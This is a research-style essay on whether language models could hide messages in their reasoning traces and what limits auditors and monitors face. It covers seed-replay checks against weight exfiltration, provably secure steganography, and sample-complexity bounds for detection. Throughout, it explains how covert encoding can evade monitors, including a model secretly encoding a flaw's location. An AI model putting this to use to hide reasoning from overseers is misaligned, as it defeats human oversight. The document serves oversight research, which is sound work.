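A sender cannot convey a message without error if the message has more entropy than the texts that carry it, rounded up to a whole bit. This limit holds whether or not the sender cares about detection. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) prove it in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, using Claude Shannon's work on data compression. The limit exists because, for any given key, two different messages must never produce the same text, or the receiver could not tell them apart. The texts must therefore vary at least as much as the messages do.

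The amount a sender can hide is limited by the entropy of the texts it actually writes. If the sender keeps to the model's usual probabilities, this limit is the entropy of an ordinary reasoning trace.

When the prompt and the model are fixed, all of that entropy comes from the sampler. It is the sum of the average uncertainty in each token draw, given the text so far. A developer can therefore lower the ceiling by reducing the temperature, which controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the most likely token, so each prompt has only one possible trace, apart from small hardware effects. This leaves no room for a message chosen independently of the prompt.

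Lowering the temperature also changes how the model behaves, so developers may prefer to keep the randomness and check how the sampler used it.

### Capacity against a particular detector

*Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (Harmsen and Pearlman, 2008) treats capacity as a property of the channel and the detector together. The texts that a detector passes form its permissible set. A hiding rate is secure if the sender can sustain it while the probability that the receiver misreads the message and the probability that the detector flags the text both tend to zero. The secure capacity is the highest such rate. The paper's general formula for it allows for noise before the detector and deliberate tampering after it.

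Without noise or tampering, the number of bits a sender can get past the detector is the base-2 logarithm of the number of permissible texts, because the sender can assign a different message to each one. Harmsen and Pearlman give the example of a detector that flags a string of bits if more than half of them are ones. It passes 11 of the 16 strings of length four, so a sender can hide about 3.5 bits in a string of that length. For any odd length, it flags exactly half of all strings, but this reduces the capacity by only one bit, which makes almost no difference for a long text.

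This kind of capacity applies only to the detector it was calculated for, and it may be much lower against a better one. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, calculate a limit for images and other media against the best possible detector. Their limit is far below the rates reported for practical hiding schemes. They attribute the gap to the detectors used to test those schemes, which may not be optimal.

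For a model that writes its own trace, a better text-only detector would help very little. A detector with few false alarms has to pass most of the traces the model is likely to write. If the trace has 5,000 bits of entropy, there are about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ likely traces, so the ones that pass can still carry nearly 5,000 hidden bits. To reduce that capacity, the auditor needs information that is not in the text.

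### Re-running the model with recorded randomness

The sampler's software computes its random numbers from a starting number called a seed. When the prompt, model and seed are fixed, only one token is correct at each position, so an auditor who knows the seed has far fewer innocent texts to allow for.

Rinberg and colleagues developed this check to protect model weights, the numbers that define a trained model. An intruder who controlled the server that runs a model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. To catch this, a secure log records each prompt, reply and seed, and a separate trusted server re-runs a random selection to check them. The check can expose a server that tampers with the choice of tokens, but not a code that the model itself has learned, because a re-run would reproduce that code.

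To check the reply, the trusted server passes the prompt and the recorded reply through the model once, which gives the token probabilities at every position. It then applies the recorded random numbers and compares the token they select with the one in the reply. Each comparison uses the text that the first server sent, so a mismatch at one position does not affect the comparisons after it. Checking the reply this way is several times faster than generating it again.

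Even an honest server's tokens do not always match the verifier's. Computers round their arithmetic, and the order in which they add numbers can change with the server's workload. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found that this leaves about 2% of tokens undetermined. Their verifier estimates how likely each token is under honest rounding errors and accepts those above a threshold. If it accepts |A| tokens at some position, a sender can convey at most log₂|A| bits there without being flagged.

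Suppose 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and all others have one. The ceiling is then about 0.02 bits per token, or 200 bits in a 10,000-token trace, compared with 5,000 bits if the auditor has only the text. Rinberg and colleagues prove a bound of this form, assuming that the receiver doesn't know the seed, the sender has time to try only a limited number of continuations, and undetermined positions occur independently. They acknowledge that a sender might find prompts with more near-ties than usual.

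The paper presents another theorem, with stricter conditions, as giving a tighter bound, but at these values its formula gives 0.86 bits per token, which is much looser. The formula treats a position with only one acceptable token as one where the wrong symbol arrives 98% of the time. With only two symbols, a channel with that error rate carries almost as much information as one that is nearly always right.

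A more general theorem covers a receiver who does know the seed. Suppose the verifier passes a reply of ℓ tokens only if its probability, given the seed, is at least 2^(−τℓ). Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(τℓ) replies can pass, and a passing reply can carry at most τℓ bits. With τ = 0.05, for example, the limit for a 10,000-token trace is 500 bits. The theorem also bounds the false-alarm rate, but that bound exceeds 100% unless τ is so high that the check restricts nothing, so false-alarm rates have to be measured experimentally.

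Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 500 prompts from real chats and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information a sender could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. It is less clear how often the check would flag honest output. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower.

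Later measurements show that mismatches in honest replies can cause frequent false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, re-ran honest replies from four models and found mismatches in 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, with at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of replies. When they set the earlier classifier to raise an alarm at the first token it labelled dangerous, it flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 replies.

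Their alternative is to combine evidence across replies. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by a factor, above 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and below 1 otherwise. Mismatches count as more suspicious when the two leading tokens were far from a tie, because rounding is then unlikely to explain them. The researchers calibrate the factors on honest replies so that the average factor for honest traffic is at most 1. The chance that honest traffic ever pushes the score up to 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts, by a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939. Allowing for calibration errors raises the limit to 1%, provided that later traffic resembles the calibration traffic.

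In tests on streams of 250 replies, the monitor raised no false alarms. It caught every sender who did not know the recorded random numbers, in a median of 6 to 14 replies depending on the model. These senders hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. Senders who knew the random numbers could stay closer to the noise in honest replies. The monitor caught every such stream on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, but none at 0.030 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about three times as many honest mismatches per token.

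At 0.030 bits per token, a 10,000-token trace could carry about 300 bits, which is more than enough for an encryption key but far too little to steal a model's weights quickly. Better pooling would not necessarily close the gap because, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out, a monitor that only counts mismatches cannot detect a sender who produces them at exactly the honest rate. The rounding noise then serves as a small cover text, and the amount a sender can hide in it again grows in proportion to the trace's length.

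## What cryptographic proofs say about detectors with limited computing power

The best possible detector has unlimited computing time, so it could try every key the sender might use. No real auditor could do that with a 128-bit key, because a computer testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years. Cryptographers therefore ask what an auditor can detect in a feasible amount of time. They have proved that some ways of hiding messages defeat every efficient detector if a standard cryptographic assumption is true.

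### Security as a game

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) defines security through a game, and a 2009 journal version by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford gives a fuller account. The auditor faces a closed box that contains either the sender's algorithm with a random secret key or only the channel, depending on a coin toss. The channel is the paper's term for the cover distribution, which gives the probability of each next piece of text, given everything written so far.

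The auditor submits a message and the text so far. If the box contains the sender, it returns a text with that message hidden inside. Otherwise it ignores the message and returns innocent text of the same length. The auditor can repeat this many times, with different messages, before guessing what is in the box. The auditor's advantage is

| P(auditor says "sender" when it is the sender) − P(auditor says "sender" when it is the channel) |.

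An auditor's advantage is its detection power minus its false-alarm rate. For an unlimited auditor, the maximum advantage is the total variation distance between the two possible distributions of replies. Hopper and colleagues consider only efficient auditors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length k. A scheme is secure if every such auditor has a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. An advantage of 2^(−k) is negligible, but 1/k¹⁰ is not. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) expresses the same idea more simply by saying that the auditor's chance of guessing correctly should be very close to 1/2.

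The auditor in this game knows the sender's algorithm, can sample innocent text at will, can look up the probability of any text and even picks the hidden messages. Only the key and the result of the coin toss are secret. A developer reading a chain of thought knows far less, so a scheme that this auditor can't detect would also escape the developer's notice.

### How a detector would break a cipher

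The security proof shows that anyone with a successful detector, however it works, could also break a pseudorandom function, a basic component of modern cryptography. The function F_K uses a secret key K to turn each input into bits that look random. It is pseudorandom if no efficient tester that can choose inputs and see the outputs can distinguish it from a truly random function, whose outputs come from coin tosses.

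The scheme uses its key only to compute F_K, which guides its choice of text. Hopper and colleagues first prove that if F_K were replaced with a truly random function, the resulting texts would have exactly the same probabilities as innocent ones. The random function's outputs would be independent of the texts' content, so using them to select texts would not make any text more or less likely.

Suppose a detector beats the real scheme. A tester can use it to test whether an unknown function f is F_K or truly random. The tester runs the detector and acts as the box. Whenever the detector submits a message, the tester runs the sender's algorithm with f in place of F_K and returns the resulting text.

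If f is F_K, the detector receives texts with hidden messages, as in the game. If f is truly random, the texts it receives have the same distribution as innocent ones. The tester can therefore output the detector's verdict and have the same advantage. A detector that flags 60% of texts with messages and 5% of innocent texts would distinguish F_K from a random function with an advantage of 0.55. If F_K is pseudorandom, no efficient detector can achieve this.

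The argument applies equally to a person's checklist, a trained classifier and a language model acting as a judge, as long as the auditor has enough computing power to run the detector. Pooling a million traces does not help, because it only gives the tester more outputs of F_K, and no feasible number of outputs lets a tester with limited computing power distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one.

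Therefore, no efficient detector works against every scheme. A detector may still work very well against a poorly designed scheme, such as one that uses the word "robust" twice as often as usual.

### What the proof assumes

The first requirement is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a familiar candidate, because recovering the primes from their product appears difficult. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function, but nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

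Hopper and colleagues also prove the converse, that secure hiding of this kind requires one-way functions. Suppose a 128-bit key protects a random message of 16,384 bits. Each key decodes a given text to only one message, so at most 2¹²⁸ messages are possible. But the text and message must look unrelated to an efficient auditor, as if any of the 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ messages were possible. Together they therefore appear to have far more entropy than they do, and cryptographers know how to turn any process with this property into a pseudorandom generator.

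In the same example, an auditor with unlimited computing power could detect the hidden message by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys on the text and checking whether any of them produces the submitted message. The probability that some key would produce that message from an innocent text is at most 2^(−16256).

An attacker with unlimited computing power may need little data to identify a key. Zhang and Li, in *On the Unicity Distance of Stego Key*, calculate the minimum as the entropy of the key divided by the hiding redundancy, which is the capacity of each symbol minus the message bits it carries. For a common method that hides bits in the pixels of an image, with half the pixels in use, the redundancy is about 0.31 bits per pixel, so the minimum for a 128-bit key is about 410 pixels. This is a lower bound, and the attack may need more. A corner of one photograph may almost fully determine the key, but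 the key can still be safe from an attacker with limited computing power, because finding it would take too long.

Besides a one-way function, the sender and receiver need a key that the auditor lacks. They don't need to share a secret in advance if the receiver publishes one key and keeps a matching one private. Von Ahn and Hopper show in *Public-Key Steganography* that this kind of hiding can be secure against auditors with limited computing power, but never against auditors with unlimited computing power.

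The sender must also be able to draw samples from the channel, and the samples must vary enough to carry a message. Hopper and colleagues assume perfect sampling, in which the sender can make independent draws and return to an earlier point to draw again. They warn that a person may be unable to do this and that a real warden would exploit that limitation. Qi and colleagues observe that language models largely allow perfect sampling.

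### Perfect security against unlimited auditors

Some schemes are perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, so even unlimited computing time does not help the auditor. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues characterised these schemes in 2023, and *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates their results.

The central idea is a coupling, which pairs two random quantities without changing the probabilities of either. Suppose a message is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the text is one of the four adjectives before "plan". One coupling chooses the word independently of the bit. Another pairs 0 with "clear" and 1 with the other three words in their usual proportions. Both keep every word at its usual frequency, so an auditor gets no evidence from either.

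Only the second coupling lets the receiver learn the message. The information that the word X gives about the message Y is

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. The first two terms are fixed at 1.75 and 1 bits. With the independent coupling, the pair has 2.75 bits of entropy and the receiver learns nothing. With the other, the pair has 1.75 bits and the receiver learns 1 bit. A sender who wants to convey as much as possible should therefore use the coupling with the lowest joint entropy, called a minimum entropy coupling. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme is perfectly secure exactly when it comes from a coupling, and that it conveys the most information exactly when the coupling has minimum entropy.

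Finding the exact minimum-entropy coupling is strongly NP-hard, as *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) notes, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds it. An approximate solution is still a coupling and loses some capacity but no security, so this difficulty does not help the auditor. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that, with the method Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proposed, the receiver sometimes decodes bits wrongly and the computation is slow for a vocabulary as large as a language model's.

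Perfect security also depends on the message looking perfectly random. To make an ordinary message look random to an auditor with unlimited computing power, the sender has to combine it with a random key that is at least as long as the message and never reused. Practical systems usually stretch a short key with a pseudorandom generator instead. Qi and colleagues, for instance, show that their method is as secure as its generator. Such a system may produce exactly the right token probabilities for random input, but it is secure only against auditors who cannot break the generator.

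### What limits the sender

A sender who can only draw samples, without seeing their probabilities, needs exponentially more samples to reliably hide more bits at once. Say the sender wants to hide λ bits in a block of text and can draw t sample blocks. For a given key, the receiver's decoding rule divides all possible blocks into 2^λ groups, one per message. Averaged over all messages, the chance that at least one sample falls into the right group is at most t/2^λ. If none does, the sender has to send a block that decodes to the wrong message or make up a block.

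A sender who makes up a block risks detection if they do not fully understand the channel. Hopper and colleagues construct a channel in which every innocent block contains a number and the value of a secret polynomial at that number. The sender has t samples, too few to work out the polynomial, but an auditor who draws a few more can work it out and check any block the sender made up. If the sender tries to hide c bits more than log₂ t, the auditor's advantage is at least about 1 − 2^(−c), provided the receiver rarely decodes wrongly. This bound is about 50% for one extra bit and 99.9% for ten.

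A scheme that must work on every channel thus needs about 2^λ samples to hide λ bits in a block, or roughly a thousand samples for 10 bits and a million for 20. Hopper and colleagues note that Dedić, Itkis, Reyzin and Russell independently proved a somewhat weaker bound that covers a broader class of schemes.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of bits per block, not with the length of the whole message. Hiding a 128-bit key in one block would take about 3 × 10³⁸ samples. Splitting it into 16 blocks of 8 bits would take about 256 samples per block, or 4,096 in total, if each block varies enough and the sender can continue from the text already sent. Someone who can request only complete traces from a model would need about a million of them to hide 20 bits in one. Message-driven sampling uses the model's token probabilities, so it avoids this repeated sampling.

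Even with unlimited samples, the sender cannot hide a fixed number of bits in every block if that number exceeds the block's minimum entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely text. For the adjective before "plan", this is 1 bit, because "clear" has probability 1/2. If the sender tries to hide 2 bits in every choice, "clear" can stand for only one of the four messages under any given key, so it appears at most a quarter of the time on average across the four. An auditor who can request each message repeatedly will notice that at least one of them produces "clear" too rarely. The earlier example could average 1.75 bits because different words carried different numbers of bits.

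Secure hiding is impossible in some channels because no one can sample them efficiently. Hopper and colleagues prove this by using the sender's algorithm as a sampler. Anyone can run it on a random key and message and keep the first piece of text it produces. If an efficient auditor could tell this text from innocent text, the scheme would not be secure. Any secure scheme that runs without outside help therefore gives an efficient way to imitate its channel. A model can easily sample its own usual reasoning, but may be unable to imitate that of a particular human expert.

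Liśkiewicz, Reischuk and Wölfel showed that a scheme can fail the definition and still be undetectable in practice, because real auditors may have to learn the channel from examples. For example, innocent traces might end with a ten-digit reference number from a random list of five billion valid ones, while a sender invents numbers instead. In the security game, the auditor can ask for the probability of any text and would soon find an invalid number among the sender's. An auditor with only a thousand innocent traces could not tell an invalid number from a valid one that had not come up yet.

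### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-generated proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It held that every algorithm for the problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

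(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where m is the number of conditions. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Simpler proofs followed within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described another a month later.

The security proof of Hopper and colleagues still holds because it does not rely on this hypothesis. It assumes a function that is hard to reverse for randomly chosen inputs, whereas the hypothesis was about the hardest formulas. The proof also requires only that breaking the function takes longer than any fixed power of the key length, and the new running time for 3-SAT still grows faster than any power of n.

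An auditor could write the search for a key as a 3-SAT problem and apply the new algorithm, but the formula would need variables for the cipher's intermediate steps as well as the key, so n would be much larger than the key length. Fortnow describes the same obstacle for other problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, where translation into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the algorithm to help.

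The practical effect is even smaller. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, and no computer could store an input with that many.

The refutation undermines any argument that relies on the hypothesis to show that finding a hidden message must take exponential time. The conclusion may still be correct, but it needs different support.

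A proof that P equals NP would matter far more. P is the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check efficiently. If P equalled NP, one-way functions could not exist, because anyone who could quickly check a proposed input could also quickly find one. Every scheme that protects long messages with a short key would fail the game, though perfectly secure schemes with keys as long as their messages would remain secure. P versus NP was still open in November 2026, when Fortnow returned to it in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland*. A proof that they differ would not show that short-key schemes are secure, since problems can be hard in the worst case but easy for random inputs.

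For now, confidence in these schemes depends on particular functions that have resisted attack. AES, a widely used cipher, is a common choice for building pseudorandom functions. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos improved an attack on a 7-round version of AES-128. The attack does not threaten the full cipher, which has 10 rounds of scrambling.

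Anthropic's later results on lattices, which underlie several newer public-key systems, are more worrying for hiding messages without a shared secret. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm that greatly reduces the computation needed to attack some structured lattices as key sizes grow. At the key sizes in current standards, however, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, and Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) likewise concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

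### From a possible scheme to a trained network

The sender in these proofs is a designed program that has a secret key, computes a pseudorandom function exactly and controls which text it sends. A model writing a chain of thought would have to do all of this with its own layers and the text it writes, while separate software samples its tokens. It would also need a key that the auditor could not recover, even though the developer has a copy of the network.

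A network is unlikely to acquire someone else's key by training on examples. If it could learn to predict F_K from a feasible number of inputs and outputs, it could be used to distinguish F_K from a random function, whose outputs nobody can predict. The definition of a pseudorandom function rules this out. A model that writes and reads its own code does not need someone else's function, because training could give it one of its own. But that function may not be pseudorandom, in which case the security proof does not apply.

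Training also puts little pressure on a model to develop a code that would defeat every efficient auditor. If training penalises a model whenever a particular monitor flags something, the model can avoid the penalty with a code that this monitor misses. The code could be as simple as a preference for "firm" over "robust", and a different detector might find it easily.

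## Why model reasoning lacks the reference that classical tests need

A preference for "firm" over "robust" reveals a hidden message only if the auditor knows how often traces without hidden messages use each word. But an auditor of a model's reasoning has only traces from the model under suspicion.

### The circular reference

Anwar and colleagues describe this problem as circular. The auditor needs a collection of traces known to be innocent to estimate the cover distribution. Identifying those traces requires already being able to detect hidden messages, which is what the auditor wanted the cover distribution for.

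The model's own token probabilities are a good reference when separate software hides the messages, because the software's choices can depart from them, but they are useless when the model itself is the sender. Suppose training has given a model a code that raises the frequency of "firm" from 12.5% to 20%. An auditor who samples a million traces from this model will conclude that 20% is normal. P_C and P_S are then the same distribution, so the likelihood-ratio test cannot detect the code.

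Anwar and colleagues point out that in the classical setting, the communication channel fixes the cover distribution from outside. But a model determines the distribution of its own traces, and normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods.

Their argument rules out a reference made from unchecked traces of the suspected model. It leaves open whether an auditor could use a source trusted for other reasons. Every method needs some standard of this kind, and their own measure, the steganographic gap, uses a trusted model in place of the cover distribution.

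### Possible substitutes

One candidate for the reference is the base model, the network trained only to predict text. Nobody has rewarded it for solving tasks or penalised it for what its traces reveal, so little in its training would have led it to develop a code.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a base model, Qwen2.5 32B, with two versions trained further with reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics problems, the token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other, whose training method restricts changes more tightly. At those rates, a 10,000-token trace would have up to 1,700 noticeably changed positions for the first version and up to 200 for the second.

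Even 200 positions are more than enough for a hidden message, and enough to make the two models easy to tell apart. If the models differed by 0.1 nats at each position, the total would be 20 nats. An auditor could then be almost certain that training had changed the traces, but would not know whether it had added a code.

Changes in words irrelevant to the task may deserve a closer look, but they also occur in ordinary training. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) generated text with models trained on mathematics and checked how highly the original model ranked each token. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", which have an obvious use in an argument. Training on worked examples shifted many kinds of words, including some irrelevant to the task, and moved the model further from its original probabilities.

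If the trained model's traces did match the base model's, the auditor could rule out any code that changes how often texts occur, but not one that keeps every text at its usual overall frequency. Unusually predictable word choices might reveal such a code, but they can also appear without one, because training can make a model more certain.

An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, should be closer in style to the finished model. But comparing the two can reveal only what changed between them, so it would miss a code already present in the checkpoint.

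Gradual change is also hard to detect by comparing neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose the scores of a model's traces follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average rises by 2 over 100 checkpoints, in equal steps of 0.02. The relative entropy is half the square of the shift, so it is 0.0002 nats per trace between neighbouring checkpoints and 2 nats between the first and the last. An auditor who compares neighbours needs about 10,000 times as many traces as one who compares the first checkpoint with the last. However, the difference between the first and the last also includes every change of style along the way.

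A different check can show whether a model uses the content of its trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) took 128 traces with their answers and replaced each trace with others of similar length written for different questions. The original answers became less likely on average for every model in the study, so the models were using the traces' content. The check cannot separate a trace's open meaning from any hidden message, because swapping the trace removes both.

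A model from another developer is less likely to share a code by chance, but its style is already different. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a simple classifier identified with very high accuracy which model had written a text. For models trained further after the base stage, it beat chance using only the first few tokens. A detector that separates a suspected model's traces from another model's may therefore have learned only the two models' styles.

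### Testing for a match without knowing the scheme

Even with a perfect reference, an auditor who does not know the hiding scheme may need far more data than one who does. Suppose a trace has 50 places where four words are equally likely, and nothing else varies. It has 4⁵⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰, possible versions, which gives it 100 bits of entropy. A sender chooses the first 49 words freely but takes the last from only two of the four. A secret rule picks those two based on the first 49 words, so that each word still appears a quarter of the time.

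An auditor who knows the rule needs about ten traces, because the sender's traces always obey it, while ten innocent traces would all obey it only once in 1,024 attempts. If the rule could be anything, an auditor who does not know it learns nothing until two traces share the same first 49 words, which takes about 2⁴⁹ traces. The auditor can then start to check whether their last words come from the same pair.

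Statisticians call this task identity testing: deciding from samples whether an unknown source matches a known reference or differs from it by at least some distance ε. Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, proved in 2008 how many samples it takes when the reference gives m outcomes equal probability. The number is of the order of

√m / ε²,

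where ε is the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes, or twice the total variation distance. The sender with the secret rule has an ε of 1. With 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes, the auditor needs about 2⁵⁰ traces, or roughly a million billion. Collecting a million traces per second would take about 36 years.

Paninski's test counts coincidences. Any two samples from the uniform source match with probability 1/m. For a source at distance ε from uniform, the probability is at least (1 + ε²)/m, because favouring some outcomes makes repeats more likely. With far fewer than √m samples, the auditor will probably see no repeats from either source. Paninski also proved that no other test can do substantially better.

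*Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (2022) gives a general requirement of at least the order of k^(n/2)/ε² traces for a sequence of n words with k options each. With four options per word, adding two words therefore quadruples this minimum.

Real traces are not uniformly distributed, which helps the auditor somewhat. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023) notes that the uniform distribution is the hardest reference to test among those with a given number of outcomes. But for a long trace with 5,000 bits of entropy, most of the probability is still spread over something like 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ versions, so the auditor would need around 2²⁵⁰⁰ traces.

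All these figures assume that an innocent source matches the reference exactly, which no substitute for the missing reference would do. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) calculated how many traces a test needs if it must allow harmless differences. If these can be up to half as large as the differences the auditor wants to catch, the number rises from about √m to about m/log m, or about 2⁹⁴ traces for 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes. It starts to rise once the harmless differences exceed about 1/√m, which here is one part in a million billion, far smaller than any change of style an auditor would notice.

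### Extra assumptions and extra access

*Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning* (2019) describes two ways to avoid such numbers. The auditor can assume that the distributions have a simple structure, or obtain something more informative than ordinary samples.

*Testing Bayesian Networks* (Canonne, Kane and colleagues, 2016) covers sources in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. For these sources, the number of samples needed can grow more slowly than the number of variables, rather than exponentially. The sender with the secret rule violates this assumption because the last word depends on all 49 others. An auditor who relies on the assumption is therefore applying it to the sender as well as to ordinary language.

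Practical tests involve similar compromises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses samples to check whether a company's online service is running the model it advertises. The tests can work with few samples partly because a few tokens usually have most of the probability at each position. One version described in *DiFR* (2025) compares texts position by position. A test that only counts matching tokens depends on how often each token appears at each position, so it could easily catch a company that had substituted a different model but would miss the secret rule, which leaves all those frequencies unchanged.

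Conditional sampling, in which the auditor fixes some of the words and redraws the others, is more powerful. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) describes such methods that need on the order of n² samples for n positions, or even √n/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. An auditor could fix the first 49 words, draw the last one ten times, and see that only two of the four possible words appeared. A developer can do this by giving the model the beginning of a trace and letting it continue. The general methods may also require fixing later words and redrawing earlier ones, which is harder with a model that writes from left to right.

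A developer with the weights of both the suspected model and the reference model can go further and compute the probability of any trace under each. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, showed that a tester who can both draw samples and look up probabilities needs a number of samples that does not depend on m at all. If P is the suspected model's distribution and Q is the reference, then

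TV = average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over traces x drawn from P.

The developer repeatedly draws a trace and computes its two probabilities. Each result lies between 0 and 1, so 10,000 traces are enough to estimate the total variation distance to within about 0.01, however long the traces are.

| What the auditor has | Order of the number of traces needed for 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes |
|---|---|
| The hiding rule and the innocent distribution | 10 |
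| An exact reference | 2⁵⁰ |
| Only samples from an exact reference | 2⁶⁷ |
| A reference with harmless differences up to half the suspicious distance | 2⁹⁴ |
| Probabilities of every trace under both models | Independent of the number of outcomes |

The sampling bounds are therefore an obstacle for outsiders who see only text. A developer with both sets of weights can measure the difference accurately but still has to find out whether a code or a change of style caused it.

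### When the developer holds the key

A model that leaves messages for itself must keep its key in its weights or in text it has read, and the developer has both. The security proof of Hopper and colleagues applies only when the auditor lacks the key, so it does not cover this situation.

The developer may still not know which of the model's habits is the key, and could look for it by decoding the model's internal activity. But running the model also lets the developer use the key without finding it.

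For example, suppose a model's instructions contain a password, either "red" or "blue", and a developer wants to know whether the model's traces reveal it. The developer runs the model on two prompts that differ only in that word. The weights give the probability of every trace under both prompts, so the formula above gives the total variation distance between the two sets of traces. For a receiver to identify the password from a trace 90% of the time, the distance must be at least 0.8. If the distance is 0.02, no reader of the text can be right more than 51% of the time.

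This comparison needs no innocent reference, because both distributions come from the suspected model. A pseudorandom code would not defeat it, because the model applies its own key when it computes the probabilities. However, a large distance proves much less than a small one. Changing one word in a prompt can slightly alter thousands of token probabilities, and over a long trace these changes can add up to a distance near 1 even when there is no code. The result also applies only to the fact that the developer varied, and only to readers who do not know the sampler's random numbers.

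### Information that only some readers can use

A model gains little from a reminder of a password it can still read in the prompt. It is more likely to need a result it has worked out, such as the position of a flaw in a program. Under Shannon's theory, such a result may contain no information.

Once the prompt, weights and random seed are fixed, the reasoning trace is fixed too, apart from small hardware effects. It then has zero entropy, so in Shannon's sense it contains no new information, hidden or otherwise, for a reader who knows all three and has unlimited computing power.

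But a reader with limited time could still learn something from the trace. Suppose the prompt contains a program of 4,096 lines with one security flaw, equally likely to be in any line. The model finds the flaw and encodes its line number, which takes 12 bits, in a trace that appears to be about variable names. The program determines the line number, so a reader with unlimited time could find the flaw without the trace. But a reader who knew the encoding and had no time to study the program would gain all 12 bits from the trace.

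In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same puzzle in general terms. Deterministic processing cannot meaningfully increase Shannon information, yet the output of a pseudorandom generator looks random to any efficient observer who lacks the seed. They conclude that the amount of information depends on the observer's computing power.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides a way to measure this. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to a reader. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average value of −log₂ of the probability that any method in V gives to the correct answer Y after seeing X. The usable information that a trace Z adds is

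I_V(Z→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z).

Here X is the program and Y is the line number. For the unlimited reader, both terms are zero, so the trace adds nothing. For a hurried reader, it adds 12 − 0 = 12 bits if the reader knows the code and 12 − 12 = 0 bits if not. Shannon's measure gives only the unlimited reader's result, while the steganographic gap compares a reader who may know the code with one who does not.

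Modest restrictions on the reader can also change the measure. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a reader limited to linear predictions, who may learn little from data that encodes the answer in a strongly non-linear way, even if the total information is high.

Some convenient rules of Shannon's theory do not hold for usable information. Anwar and colleagues note that processing a text can increase the information a reader can use. Decoding is one example. The earlier limit on detectors relied on the opposite rule for relative entropy, which processing cannot increase.

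The total usable information can also depend on the order in which a reader sees the parts. Suppose a reader with limited computing power sees two random 1,000-bit primes and then their product. The primes contain about 2,000 bits of information, and the product adds none because the reader can calculate it. If the product comes first, it contains about 2,000 bits, and the primes add roughly 1,000 more because the reader could not factor the product. An auditor therefore cannot in general bound the usable information in a trace by adding up the contributions of its tokens.

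### Which theorems still apply

The results on total variation distance and the likelihood-ratio test hold for any two distributions, including distributions of reasoning traces. They give useful numbers when the developer can specify both distributions, as in the password comparison. Without an innocent distribution, Cachin's ε has no definite value, so nobody can certify that a model's traces are ε-secure or that they are not.

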